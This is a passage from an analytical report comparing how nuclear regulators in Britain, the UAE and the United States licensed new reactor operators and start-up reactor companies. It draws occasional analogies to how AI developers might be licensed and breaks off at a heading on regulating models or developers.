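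ONR granted the licence in May 2024, almost four years after the application. As it had with Hinkley Point, ONR stressed that the licence did not permit nuclear-related construction to begin.

### Has the 2012 judgement held?

ONR enforces ordinary health and safety law at Hinkley Point C as well as the nuclear licence, and its enforcement has often concerned dangers found on any large building site. In March 2022 a scaffolder fell five metres. ITV News' *Worker at Hinkley Point C falls five metres from scaffolding sparking new* (2022) reports that ONR found the main civil works contractor, Bylor, had failed to plan and supervise the work properly. Later that year a falling wall of steel mesh seriously injured one worker, and another died in a separate accident. The Construction Index's *Fire enforcement notice served on Hinkley Point JV* (2025) reports that ONR was prosecuting over both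 accidents, and had charged NNB GenCo as well as Bylor over the death.

In 2025 ONR also took action against NNB GenCo over its tower cranes. During routine checks, a crane operator had found a failed pin between two sections of a mast and cracking in the mast itself. ONR's *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Limited served with improvement notice* (2025) describes the resulting order, which required the company to correct its arrangements. The company had complied by July, according to ONR's *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd complies with Improvement Notice* (2025).

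Fire precautions were a wider problem. In December 2025 ONR served a notice on Bylor after finding faults including inadequate emergency lighting. It also took into account several similar findings from earlier inspections. Five other contractors received notices after inspectors found combustible waste on emergency stairs and too few escape routes, according to *Fire safety shortfalls uncovered at Hinkley Point C as inspectors issue enforcement*, a local news report. In June 2026 ONR served two more notices on Bylor's partner companies after a panel used to mould concrete fell about 29 metres and a worker suffered serious injuries. ONR's *Extension of two improvement notices after Hinkley Point C incident* (2026) states that there was no risk to nuclear safety.

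The repeated fire findings are relevant to the 2012 judgement because they suggest that contractors did not always learn from earlier inspections, a failure that a licensee is supposed to notice and correct. The cases above do not show that the reactors will be unsafe. Without figures for the hours worked, they also can't show that the site is more dangerous than others.

There is less evidence on nuclear quality, but it is more relevant. In its 2022 Sizewell assessment, ONR noted that the Hinkley project had acknowledged weaknesses in managing its supply chain, notably in overseeing manufacturers and in dealing with counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items. A substandard part can remain in a plant long after construction ends. This was also the area in which ONR had the least to examine in 2012. In February 2026, inspectors examined NNB GenCo's quality function and found good practice and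 several areas for improvement, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53844* (2026).

Rachel Gilmour, a local member of Parliament, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that she had been "inundated with whistleblowers" worried about bullying at the site, and that ONR had stepped up its scrutiny as a result. Pashby (2026), in *Regulator says additional scrutiny was not required over Hinkley Point C bullying*, reports that ONR is understood to dispute this and to believe no extra scrutiny was needed. This disagreement does not settle whether the complaints were justified. If they were, the bullying would matter for nuclear safety too, because people who fear their managers are less likely to report problems such as a bad weld.

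On this evidence, ONR's 2012 judgement was partly right. ONR decided only that NNB GenCo was ready for the early stages and would keep developing. The company has since taken the project through years of construction, but its control of contractors has developed less well than ONR hoped.

Some critics think that Britain's regulators work too slowly for the safety they achieve. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* says that an official taskforce led by John Fingleton found an "overly complex" nuclear system that favoured process over safe outcomes. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR and the Environment Agency have since told ministers how they will speed up licensing. The taskforce was criticising the whole system, including planning and environmental rules, so its finding does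 not show that ONR wasted the 6,000 days it spent on NNB GenCo. ONR's work did lead to changes to the company's board. But the decision that followed did not permit any nuclear construction, and nobody has tested whether half as many days would have led to the same result.

NNB GenCo's behaviour as an operator is still unknown. The local report on the fire notices gives 2031 as the expected opening date, 19 years after the licence, and puts the cost at £46 billion, up from £18 billion in 2017. Many of the people ONR interviewed in 2012 will probably have left by then. Their successors will have an expensive plant to pay for, and will have to decide whether an engineer's concern justifies shutting down a reactor that is earning money.

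## How did the United Arab Emirates license its first reactor operator?

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both the operator and the regulator were new, whereas NNB GenCo was a new operator whose regulator, ONR, could draw on decades of British licensing. The UAE government set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in September 2009. Three months later, the government set up the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to build the country's first nuclear power plant, four Korean-designed reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. Nawah Energy Company, which was to run the reactors, was founded in May 2016. When FANR licensed Nawah in February 2020, the first reactor had been complete for almost two years.

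### Applying for a company that did not exist

UAE law requires one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to load fuel and operate it. Al Saadi and Winter (2019), in *Nuclear Security*, describe how FANR, their employer, handled both. ENEC applied to build units 1 and 2 in December 2010, and FANR approved the application on 17 July 2012. ENEC applied for the operating licence on 26 March 2015. It applied on behalf of Nawah, according to ENEC's *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, and the Operating License*, although Nawah was not established until 14 months later.

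FANR assessed the reactor before the organisation that would run it. It could do this because its specialists could check the cooling systems and the site without knowing who would work in the control room. In March 2019 Christer Viktorsson, then FANR's director-general, said that FANR had to review the application, verify that the builders had met the requirements, and judge whether the organisation was ready. He told reporters that FANR had nearly finished with the documents, but that the timing was now "purely in their hands", meaning Nawah's and ENEC's, according to Gulf News' *Operating licence for Barakah Nuclear Plant in final stages of approval*.

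Al Saadi and Winter, who worked on security, describe that part of the review. FANR sent ENEC more than 150 requests for information on the security chapter alone. In May 2017 it rejected ENEC's first assessment of the plant's vulnerability to attack, which lacked the information FANR needed to begin its review. ENEC revised its cyber security manual six times before FANR accepted it. In November 2019 ENEC staged a security exercise with scenarios up to the most serious attack that the plant's defences must be able to withstand. FANR allowed two of the eight steps in the cyber security programme to wait until after fuel loading, with one due in 2020 and the other in 2022.

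In its whole review of unit 1, FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application, made more than 185 inspections and requested about 2,000 additional pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. These totals measure effort, and at ValuJet effort had not ensured that inspectors looked in the right places. When FANR announced the totals, it did not say how many of the inspections and requests concerned the organisation or what the inspectors found.

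### A finished plant waits for its operator

ENEC had planned to have unit 1 in commercial operation in 2017. That year it announced a delay, partly to allow time for international assessments and partly to reinforce the staff's "operational proficiency" (Dalton, 2020, *Barakah / UAE Regulator Conducting ‘Rigorous And Stringent’ Reviews*).

An IAEA team spent about two and a half weeks at Barakah in September and October 2017, when unit 1 was 96 per cent complete and ENEC still expected to load fuel in 2018. It made 10 recommendations and 11 suggestions. It wanted Nawah to supervise contractors' maintenance better and to finish its programme of regular equipment tests. It also wanted tighter control of design changes that the contractor made during construction, so that procedures and training would match the plant as built.

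Construction of unit 1 ended in March 2018. Two months later, Nawah finished reviewing its own readiness and forecast that fuel loading would begin between the end of 2019 and early 2020. It needed the time to finish training operators and obtain approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

The IAEA returned that summer to review the country's whole nuclear programme. Its team made ten recommendations and seven suggestions at the end of the visit, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*, but the final report (IAEA, 2018) listed nine recommendations and eight suggestions. The team found that, before loading fuel, Nawah still had to finish its operating procedures, complete the training and certification of key staff, and make adequate arrangements for maintenance, which the IAEA had also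 raised the year before. World Nuclear News noted that the IAEA also praised FANR for requesting an Operational Readiness Report. This was the IAEA's first such review of a country so close to starting its first reactor, so the reviewers were also trying out their method.

Nawah could not get its licence without certified operators. World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification* reports that the first 15 completed a three-year programme, with training in South Africa, South Korea, the United States and the UAE, and that FANR inspected the programme throughout. FANR certified them in 2019, so they must have begun around 2016. Unit 1 was originally due to enter service in 2017, so this group could not have been ready in time unless Nawah lengthened the course because of the delay.

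In November 2019 the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body whose members review one another's plants, examined operator performance, maintenance, work planning and emergency preparations at unit 1. WANO concluded that the unit was ready to start, according to ENEC, which announced the result on 28 January 2020. The trade publication MEES read the announcement as a public nudge to FANR. FANR's board approved the licence on 16 February, and Nawah had begun loading fuel by 19 February (Nawah, 2020).

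MEES also attributed the delay to a scandal over faked safety certificates in Korea's nuclear industry. Both explanations may be right, because the scandal could have delayed Shin-Kori 3, Barakah's reference plant in Korea, from which ENEC was drawing lessons. But the scandal does not explain why Nawah still lacked finished procedures and certified staff when unit 1 was complete.

At Barakah, then, a completed plant clearly had to wait until the organisation that would run it was ready. The case is weaker evidence that FANR would resist pressure from an operator. Nawah's own review had postponed fuel loading to about the date it received the licence, so FANR never had to refuse a company that publicly claimed to be ready, except perhaps during the three weeks after ENEC's announcement.

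### Where the experience came from

The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which led the consortium that built Barakah, owns 18 per cent of Nawah, and ENEC owns the rest. KEPCO therefore had a stake in how well the plant ran but much less control than EDF had over NNB GenCo. Korean specialists supported testing before start-up, and a Korean company was to do most of the maintenance under a long-term agreement. The IAEA's 2017 summary describes these roles but does not give the number of Korean staff seconded to the project, so outsiders cannot judge how heavily Nawah depended on them.

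The contracts were meant to keep Nawah in charge. ENEC's side took control of each unit when fuel went into the reactor, while the Korean contractor kept the financial risk until the unit was substantially complete. Nawah had to review and approve critical steps in advance, such as changes in reactor power. The new operator could therefore use the contractor's skill without letting the contractor decide how fast to raise the power, provided that Nawah's managers understood enough to refuse a step.

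Nawah also recruited internationally. The IAEA's 2017 team praised its leadership programme, which was designed for an organisation of many nationalities. By 2022 FANR had certified 139 operators for Barakah, 51 of them Emirati, according to ENEC. By November 2023 it had certified 215, 78 of them Emirati, according to World Nuclear News' *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence*. Nearly two thirds were foreigners at both dates. Nationality is only a rough guide to experience, but the country had no earlier reactors, so it had few ways other than hiring foreigners to find people who had run one.

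Korean experience did not extend to the plant's system of physical protection against intruders. Al Saadi and Winter note that KEPCO had no part in designing this system, which was the first of its kind in the UAE. FANR rejected ENEC's vulnerability assessment in this area.

FANR also drew on foreign experience. It used NRC documents as the basis for its guidance on cyber security and on identifying the equipment an attacker would target. In an early review, IAEA experts were impressed by how fast the UAE had established FANR. The regulator also relied on foreign experts, and it measured its progress partly by how far it had replaced them with Emiratis. Emiratis made up 90 per cent of the team that reviewed unit 4, and by March 2026 they were 78 per cent of FANR's nuclear inspectors, according to Aletihad (2026).

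Relying on outside advice also made the reviews less independent. The IAEA helped the UAE develop its nuclear programme and repeatedly reviewed the results. When the agency delivered its 2018 findings, Mikhail Chudakov, an IAEA deputy director general, said it was glad to have contributed to "the programme's success". Reviewers who have advised a country for ten years know it well, but they may also want it to succeed.

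An authority that licensed AI developers would probably be as new as FANR was. It could hire experienced inspectors from other industries and adapt those industries' guides. But when a developer trained a more capable model than anyone had trained before, neither the developer nor the authority would have an equivalent of Shin-Kori 3 to use as a reference.

### The later units

If experience makes licensing quicker, the later units should have taken less time to license than the earlier ones. The table uses dates from Al Saadi and Winter, ENEC, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

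| Unit | Operating application | Operating licence | Commercial operation | Months from licence to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2015 | February 2020 | April 2021 | 14 |
| 2 | March 2015 | March 2021 | March 2022 | 12 |
| 3 | 2017 | June 2022 | February 2023 | 8 |
| 4 | 2017 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 |

The time from application to licence did not shrink. It was about five years for units 1 and 3 and about six for units 2 and 4. But ENEC applied for the reactors in pairs, and FANR could not license a unit before it was built, so these times partly reflect construction. The wait after construction is more informative, and it fell from 23 months for unit 1 to seven for unit 3, which ENEC declared complete in November 2021. FANR made more than 185 inspections for unit 1 and, according to World Nuclear News' *Third Barakah unit receives operating licence*,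 more than 120 for unit 3.

FANR had probably become more efficient. All four reactors also have the same design, so the answers to many of the 2,000 questions about unit 1 would have applied to unit 3. By then, Nawah had written procedures, a pool of certified operators and two running reactors, so FANR could look at what the company did instead of what it planned to do. The dates don't show how much each of these factors mattered. An AI developer's next model may differ far more from its last one than unit 3 did from unit 1, so a regulator should expect to save less time.

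The time between licence and commercial operation depends more on Nawah, which had to load the fuel and test the reactor at rising power. That time fell from 14 months for unit 1 to eight for unit 3, then rose to ten for unit 4. Nawah may have learned to start reactors faster, although the Covid-19 pandemic could partly explain why unit 1 took longer.

### How the plant has run

All four units have operated commercially since September 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. By December 2026 they had completed about 16.5 reactor-years of commercial operation with no publicly known nuclear accident. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a yearly accident risk of up to 18 per cent per reactor, so it adds little to the evidence from the design and from reactors elsewhere.

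In 2022 an IAEA team spent five days checking unit 1 and found that the plant had fully addressed the 2017 findings, according to *IAEA commends UAE nuclear plants operational safety*. This is good evidence that Nawah corrects faults when outsiders point them out, but it came late. In 2017 the plant's managers had said they would accept a follow-up visit in about 18 to 24 months, which would have been before fuel loading. By the time the team came, two reactors were running, so FANR had to decide on both without that confirmation.

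On 17 May 2026, a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost grid power. Emergency diesel generators supplied the electricity that a reactor needs for cooling even after it shuts down. Radiation levels stayed normal. A six-person IAEA team visited in October and found that the response had been effective and that staff had restored outside power quickly. The team also recommended stronger emergency arrangements and better coordination between safety and security. Although the government had invited the team, its findings were about a real event, which shows more about an organisation than a rehearsal can.

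Another IAEA team looked at how FANR learns from the plant's operation. The team praised FANR's programme but saw room to improve staff qualification requirements and the assessment of human and organisational factors, according to the state news agency WAM's *IAEA recognises UAE’s progress in nuclear safety following five years of Barakah* (2026). Assessing those factors was the skill FANR had most needed when it judged Nawah, and it still had work to do on it after more than five years of supervising reactors. In June 2026, FANR was also still drafting a regulation on enforcement actions and fines, according to Zawya's *FANR Board of Management advances key regulatory priorities*.

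The public depends largely on Nawah and the government for information about the operator's daily performance. In its own account, reported by OGN News, the UAE credits Nawah with effective refuelling outages and a stronger safety culture, and cites independent assessments as support. Without seeing those assessments, outsiders can't tell how often equipment failed, how many mistakes operators made, or whether staff reported them freely.

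The government that owns the plant also created its regulator, FANR. Hamad Al Kaabi, who now heads FANR, was previously both deputy chairman of its board and the UAE's representative to the IAEA. When he announced unit 4's licence in 2023, he called the country a "role model" for others starting nuclear programmes. None of this proves that FANR is lenient. It keeps eight inspectors permanently at Barakah, according to WAM's *FANR Director-General visits Barakah Nuclear Power Plant, highlights continuous regulatory oversight* (2026). But FANR's ties to the government are a reason to want to see the inspection findings as well as the number of inspections.

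### What the delay cost and what it bought

Neither ENEC nor FANR appears to have published a cost for the delay, but the lost electricity can be estimated. Gulf News' *How Barakah Nuclear Power Plant made the UAE a global clean energy* reports that the four units produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year, or about ten each. Over the 23 months between completion and licence, unit 1 could have produced about 19 terawatt-hours, nearly half of what the whole plant produces in a year. Based on ENEC's estimate of the emissions Barakah prevents, the delay added about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both figures are upper limits, because Nawah would have needed some months for testing and start-up anyway.

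The wait also tied up money in an idle reactor. The whole plant cost $24.4 billion, according to Dawn (2018). If unit 1 accounted for a quarter of that, 23 months of waiting cost about $470 million at an assumed financing rate of 4 per cent a year.

When construction ended, Nawah had unfinished procedures and no certified operators. It used the wait to complete the procedures and get operators certified before loading fuel. Starting in March 2018 would have meant running the reactor without either, which FANR's rules did not allow. In that sense, the wait almost certainly made unit 1 safer than an immediate start would have.

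It is harder to say whether all 23 months were necessary, or whether Nawah could have avoided the wait by recruiting and training earlier. ENEC founded Nawah almost four years after construction began, and the record does not show what a better-prepared operator would have improved. Comparing the control room crews' simulator test results from 2018 with those from just before fuel loading would help answer this, but the results do not appear to be public.

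## How are start-up reactor companies being licensed now?

NNB GenCo and Nawah were new companies with large, established owners. Regulators now also deal with reactor companies that, like AI laboratories, are young, depend on investors and are in a hurry. One of them, Last Energy, was founded in 2019 by Bret Kugelmass, who had sold a drone company, and raised $100 million from investors in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026), a reposted commentary. The company is dealing with three authorities in two countries and has yet to start a reactor.

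### Last Energy in Britain

Last Energy plans to build four 20-megawatt reactors at Llynfi in South Wales. It began early talks with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in May 2024 and announced in early 2025 that it would seek a nuclear site licence. It skipped generic design assessment, a voluntary review of a reactor design that isn't tied to a particular site. ONR will therefore assess the design, the site and the operator together during site licensing (ONR, 2025).

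From February to June 2025, ONR and the Environment Agency carried out a preliminary design review covering three topics that Last Energy had chosen: organisational plans, the environment and decommissioning, and safety analysis. According to ONR's summary, the company defined environmental and security roles more clearly and promised to establish a design authority in Britain earlier than planned. The promise matters because the parent company is American, and without its own engineers the British subsidiary would have to trust its parent's judgement on every design change.

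The review also covered Last Energy's proposal to rely entirely on two passive safety systems, which work through natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps. ONR advised that this was possible in principle, but that the company would need strong evidence. The regulators also warned that British waste repositories might not be able to take some of the reactor's materials.

Early advice can settle points like these. A company learns which ideas a regulator would reject and which problems to solve while the design is still cheap to change. But the regulators said the review did not replace licensing. They had seen early plans on three topics and no full safety case. The company picked the topics, so it could have left out its weakest areas. Inspectors are now advising it on a wider list of topics, including nuclear security and its rights to the site. Site rights were one of the two obstacles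 that delayed Sizewell C.

The advice also gave ONR some evidence about the company. The regulators called Last Energy's conduct "professional and constructive" and noted that it had responded to their comments. Any applicant has good reason to cooperate at this stage, so ONR will learn more from whether the British design authority is set up on time and has enough engineers.

Companies can make regulators' advice sound like approval. The regulators wrote that a licence decision by December 2027 "could be achieved" if Last Energy delivered good submissions on schedule. The company's announcement repeated the condition, but the Nuclear Industry Association's *Company's South Wales Project Advances Towards 2027 Licensing Target* also presents the review as confirming "that a pathway exists". Last Energy had originally planned to finish construction by 2027, according to Pashby's *New images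 reveal details about Last Energy's Welsh micro reactor plans* (2026).

In late September 2026, ONR still listed Last Energy as preparing its application. That left the company about 15 months to apply and get a decision. ONR took 16 months from application to licence for NNB GenCo and almost four years for Sizewell C. Last Energy also needs planning consent, and told Welsh ministers in June that it intended to apply for it in July.

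### Why the NRC turned Oklo down

Oklo, a California company, applied to the NRC in March 2020 to build and operate Aurora, a small reactor in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 and gave its reasons in *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022).

The application had gaps from the start. NRC staff would normally have held it back until Oklo filled them. Instead they accepted it and devised a two-step review, in which they would spend five months resolving four basic issues before scheduling the full assessment. Two of the issues remained open almost two years later:

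- **The maximum credible accident**, which is the worst accident that the designers consider realistic.
- **Safety classification**, which determines the equipment that must meet the strictest standards.

Oklo had invented its own methods for both. It concluded that Aurora needed no equipment in the strictest class to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. This may be true of a very small reactor, but Oklo did not explain its reasoning in enough detail. The staff held public meetings, examined internal documents and sent formal questions. Oklo asked for a pause in December 2020, then submitted two reports on its methods in July 2021. The staff judged the reports too conceptual for anyone to repeat the analysis, and found nothing substantive in the revised versions.

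The NRC therefore refused the application because it lacked information about the design. It did not find Aurora unsafe, and it left Oklo free to reapply. It also made no finding about Oklo's organisation, although the letter contains some evidence about it. Oklo had met the staff several times before applying, but it did not use their feedback in the application and later changed the design. It had also tried out a method for choosing which accidents to analyse, which the NRC later endorsed, but then used a different one. The letter gives only the NRC's account, and a company with an unusual design may have good reasons to depart from a standard method. Still, early advice is of little use if the company ignores it or later changes the design.

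### Kairos Power's smaller first step

Kairos Power, another Californian start-up, began with a test reactor instead of a commercial one. In December 2023 the NRC gave it a permit to build Hermes, a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Kairos needs a separate operating licence to run the reactor.

A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so a new developer's mistakes should do less harm. Kairos also stayed with the NRC, which would have to license its commercial plants. By the time the NRC decides whether to license one, it could have seen how the company handled construction defects, trained its operators and responded to inspectors.

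### The Department of Energy's pilot programme

Other start-ups went through the US Department of Energy (DOE) instead of the NRC. DOE can authorise reactors for research and demonstration, while the NRC licenses commercial ones. In May 2025 President Trump set DOE a goal of having at least three test reactors reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

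DOE closed its first round of applications on 21 July 2025. Twenty-two days later it chose 11 projects from 10 companies (DOE, *Department of Energy Announces Initial Selections for New Reactor Pilot Program*, 2025). The companies pay all the costs. DOE would consider designs with "a reasonable chance to operate" by the deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs*. *Inside DOE's 10 Reactor Fleet Program*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, recommended the programme to developers with a nearly final design and a plan for obtaining fuel. Three weeks would have been too short for a study like the one ONR made of NNB GenCo's board, staffing and contracts.

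After selection, a company must sign a partnership agreement and a safety design agreement, obtain approval of a preliminary and then a final safety analysis, and undergo a readiness review. The readiness review is where DOE most clearly examines the organisation. Oklo's review confirmed its "engineering, organisational, and operational readiness" to start a test reactor called Groves, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026), which does not describe what the reviewers checked or found.

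Four of the 11 projects had reached criticality by 22 November 2026. The table draws on Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), which is another reposted commentary, and on four more detailed reports: POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) and *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), and World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026).

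| Project | Place | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 June; since dismantled to make way for a successor |
| Valar, Ward 250 | Utah | Critical on 18 June; then began raising power |
| Aalo, Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 July; work has begun on a reactor to produce electricity |
| Oklo, Groves-1 | Texas | Critical on 5 August; cleared for unrestricted operation by 12 November |
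| Radiant, Kaleidos | Idaho National Laboratory | Final safety analysis approved; in readiness review |
| Last Energy, PWR-5 | Texas | Final safety analysis approved; readiness review is next |
| Oklo, Aurora | Idaho National Laboratory | Preliminary safety analysis approved |

The other four projects had no reported start-up. DOE counted four successes by the July deadline, but the third, Deployable Energy's Unity, came through a separate initiative (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*).

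These first tests took place at almost zero power, when a reactor produces very little heat and builds up few radioactive products, so an accident would do far less harm than at full power. The tests showed that a company could buy fuel, build a core and follow a loading procedure, but they hardly tested its cooling systems or how its operators would handle a serious fault. Aalo listed setting up an operating organisation as one of four things its test was meant to show, according to POWER Magazine's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). At Idaho, however, the companies worked beside a laboratory with decades of reactor experience, so their success is evidence of the laboratory's ability as well as their own.

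AI developers can also start small, by training weaker models. But nobody can yet calculate what dangerous abilities a new model will have, the way engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a zero-power reactor will produce.

### Oklo's return

Jacob DeWitte was Oklo's chief executive when the NRC refused to license Aurora, and he still runs the company. Oklo's first reactor started up about four and a half years after the refusal, under a different authority. Oklo (2026) plans to use Groves-1 to train and qualify staff for its later reactors, and has already recorded where operators look during a start-up so it can improve the controls.

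Groves-1 is a low-power isotope reactor, so it does not resolve the NRC's questions about Aurora. DOE's approval of Aurora's preliminary safety analysis in June 2026 is more relevant because the analysis covers accidents and safety controls, on which the NRC had found too little information. Either Oklo has since done the missing work or DOE accepted less. Comparing the 2021 reports with the new analysis would help show which. Oklo is also pursuing an NRC licence for commercial operation.

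### Speed and scrutiny

Supporters of the programme think that slow regulation has kept useful reactors from being built. In its launch announcement, DOE complained that the federal government had "stymied" them, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE announces new pathway to test advanced reactors*. Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC in December 2024, arguing that very small reactors should not need an NRC licence. The case is paused, and the states have filed to leave it. In October 2026, Last Energy filed the first part of an application for an NRC construction permit in Texas.

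Oklo's case offers a better argument for speed. Oklo and the NRC spent 22 months exchanging documents about an unbuilt reactor. A small test reactor can replace some of those documents with measurements, and its crew gains experience that no application can provide. Aalo went from its founding to a chain reaction in under three years and set up its own safety programmes along the way, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* (2026). ONR spent longer than that assessing NNB GenCo before the company had a reactor.

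Critics doubt that DOE can supervise so many projects properly. The American Nuclear Society quotes a group that found DOE's capacity to support many more projects "unclear" and wanted the NRC to stay fully involved. DOE also has a conflict of interest, because in this programme it both promotes and regulates nuclear power. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s partly to separate those two roles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department had to meet the July target, signed Aalo's approval to load fuel.

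Meeting the deadline does not show that the scrutiny was adequate, because a few weeks of operation at almost zero power would probably go well even if the reviewers had missed serious weaknesses in a company.

The results may soon influence commercial licences. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors authorised by DOE or the military. Applicants must still show that the earlier work meets the NRC's rules and account for any changes. Reusing earlier work makes sense for measurements of how neutrons behave, which should be the same whoever supervised the test. It would make less sense to reuse a judgement that the managers were ready, because running a test reactor with a small crew is much easier than running a fleet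 of power stations.

### Design or company

None of these authorities has publicly refused or delayed a start-up because its organisation was too weak. The NRC refused Oklo for reasons to do with its design. ONR has advised Last Energy on its organisation but has no application to decide. DOE considered organisational readiness but apparently hasn't published detailed findings. The start-ups therefore provide less evidence of how regulators handle an unready organisation than Barakah, where a finished reactor waited for certified operators.

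ONR's decision on Last Energy could be the first clear judgement of a start-up's organisation, because ONR must be satisfied with an applicant's governance, staff and management before it recommends a licence. In the United States, Antares plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027, and Aalo hopes to produce electricity the same year. If the companies report their equipment failures and operator errors honestly, regulators will be able to compare those reports with the readiness reviews.

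## Should the technology and the organisation be approved separately?

The NRC refused Oklo because of gaps in its reactor design, while Barakah's finished reactor could not start until its operators were ready. Some regulators assess the technology and the organisation separately. A technology approval means the regulator accepts a design or product, whoever uses it. An operator licence permits a named organisation to carry out a hazardous activity. If AI law had both, a new developer might be able to rely on an approval another firm had already earned, and the authority could concentrate on the new developer's people and procedures.

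### Britain's design assessment and site licence

In Britain a reactor vendor can ask ONR to assess a design before anyone has applied to run it. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) divides this generic design assessment into three steps. In the first, which takes about a year, ONR and the vendor agree on what the assessment will cover. ONR then spends another year looking for any basic fault that would rule out the design, and about two years examining samples of the safety and security case in detail. If satisfied, ONR gives the vendor a Design Acceptance Confirmation, valid for ten years.

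The confirmation is not legally binding, and a company may apply for a site licence without one. It is useful because ONR will not reassess the same material when a licensee wants to start building, unless the design has changed. A newcomer that buys the reactor also benefits from several years of finished regulatory work.

Generic design assessment does not consider the organisation that will operate the plant, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021). When that organisation applies for a site licence, ONR judges it along with the site and the safety case, as it did with NNB GenCo. The licence belongs to one corporate body, which cannot transfer it. A company that takes over the site must show that it is fit to hold a replacement licence.

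The design approval leaves some matters open. ONR records these as "assessment findings", which the future licensee must resolve. They include choices about how to run the plant and questions that nobody can answer until it is partly built. For the UK HPR1000, a reactor that the Chinese company CGN and EDF put forward in 2017, *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design* told the future operator to set up arrangements to manage the design's environmental assumptions and commitments. Such a finding matters most to a new company, which has no long-serving staff who remember what the designers assumed. If they assumed that somebody would test a valve every month, for example, the operator has to know that.

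### The American combined licence

In the United States, the NRC can certify a reactor design by issuing a rule. A company that wants to build and run the reactor then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and, after further checks, operation. *Combined Licenses*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows the applicant to refer to a certified design but still requires the applicant to describe its own organisation, management controls, training and emergency plans. Another part of the code, also on eCFR, requires the NRC to find the applicant technically and financially qualified before issuing the licence.

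The same rules tie a certified design to the company that obtained the certification. The NRC will normally accept an application that refers to the design only if that company supplies it. Another supplier must first show that it is qualified, so a newcomer can't build from the published documents alone. This is probably because a supplier needs to know the reasons for the design as well as the design itself.

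The NRC's newest licensing route still separates approval of the technology from approval of the organisation. eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* lists design certifications and licences as different applications. The route took effect on 29 April 2026 alongside the existing ones, according to a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

### Aircraft and airlines

In aviation, a company that designs an aircraft gets a type certificate from the FAA by showing that the design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate confirming that it matches the approved type and is fit to fly. An airline needs an operating certificate, for which the FAA examines its managers, manuals, training and maintenance. ValuJet therefore never had to prove that the DC-9 was a sound design, and could start with two second-hand DC-9s, a type that other airlines had flown since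 the 1960s.

ValuJet's crash also shows how the two certificates can leave a hazard uncovered. The class D cargo hold was part of an approved aircraft, but its fire protection could work only if nobody loaded cargo that produced its own oxygen. The aircraft's designers could not control what was loaded, so the hold's safety depended on the airline.

### What separation saves and what it misses

Suppose a regulator needs *D* staff days to review a design and *O* to review an operator. Reviewing both afresh for each of *n* operators takes *n*(*D* + *O*) days. Approving the design once and each operator separately takes *D* + *nO* days, which saves (*n* − 1)*D*, or nothing if there is only one operator. If *O* is 6,000, the figure for NNB GenCo, and *D* is 20,000, which is a guess, separate approvals cut the work for five operators from 130,000 days to 50,000.

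Reusing a design does not speed up the review of the operator. Sizewell C copied Hinkley Point C wherever possible but still waited almost four years for its licence because of its land rights and shareholders' agreement.

Separate approval can also make responsibility clearer. The vendor answers questions about the design, but under British law, the licensee remains responsible for safety even when ONR has accepted the design. The licensee therefore can't cite the vendor's confirmation as a defence.

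British regulators now want to finish design assessments within two years, not counting the first step, according to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. They acknowledge that some applicants skip generic design assessment, as Last Energy did, and plan to ask the same basic questions about a design whether it comes from a vendor or with a licence application. In May 2026 they adopted a policy on using foreign regulators' judgements, announced in ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). The reuse of assessments is therefore spreading, but only for designs.

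The main objection to separate approval is that a design's safety depends on assumptions, some of which are about the operator. ONR will not assess a novel control system on its own because it can't reach a balanced judgement without considering the rest of the plant. A related problem arises when a licensee alters an approved design, because ONR may have to reassess the altered part and anything else the change affects. Engineers can usually trace those effects through a reactor.

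### Regulating models or developers

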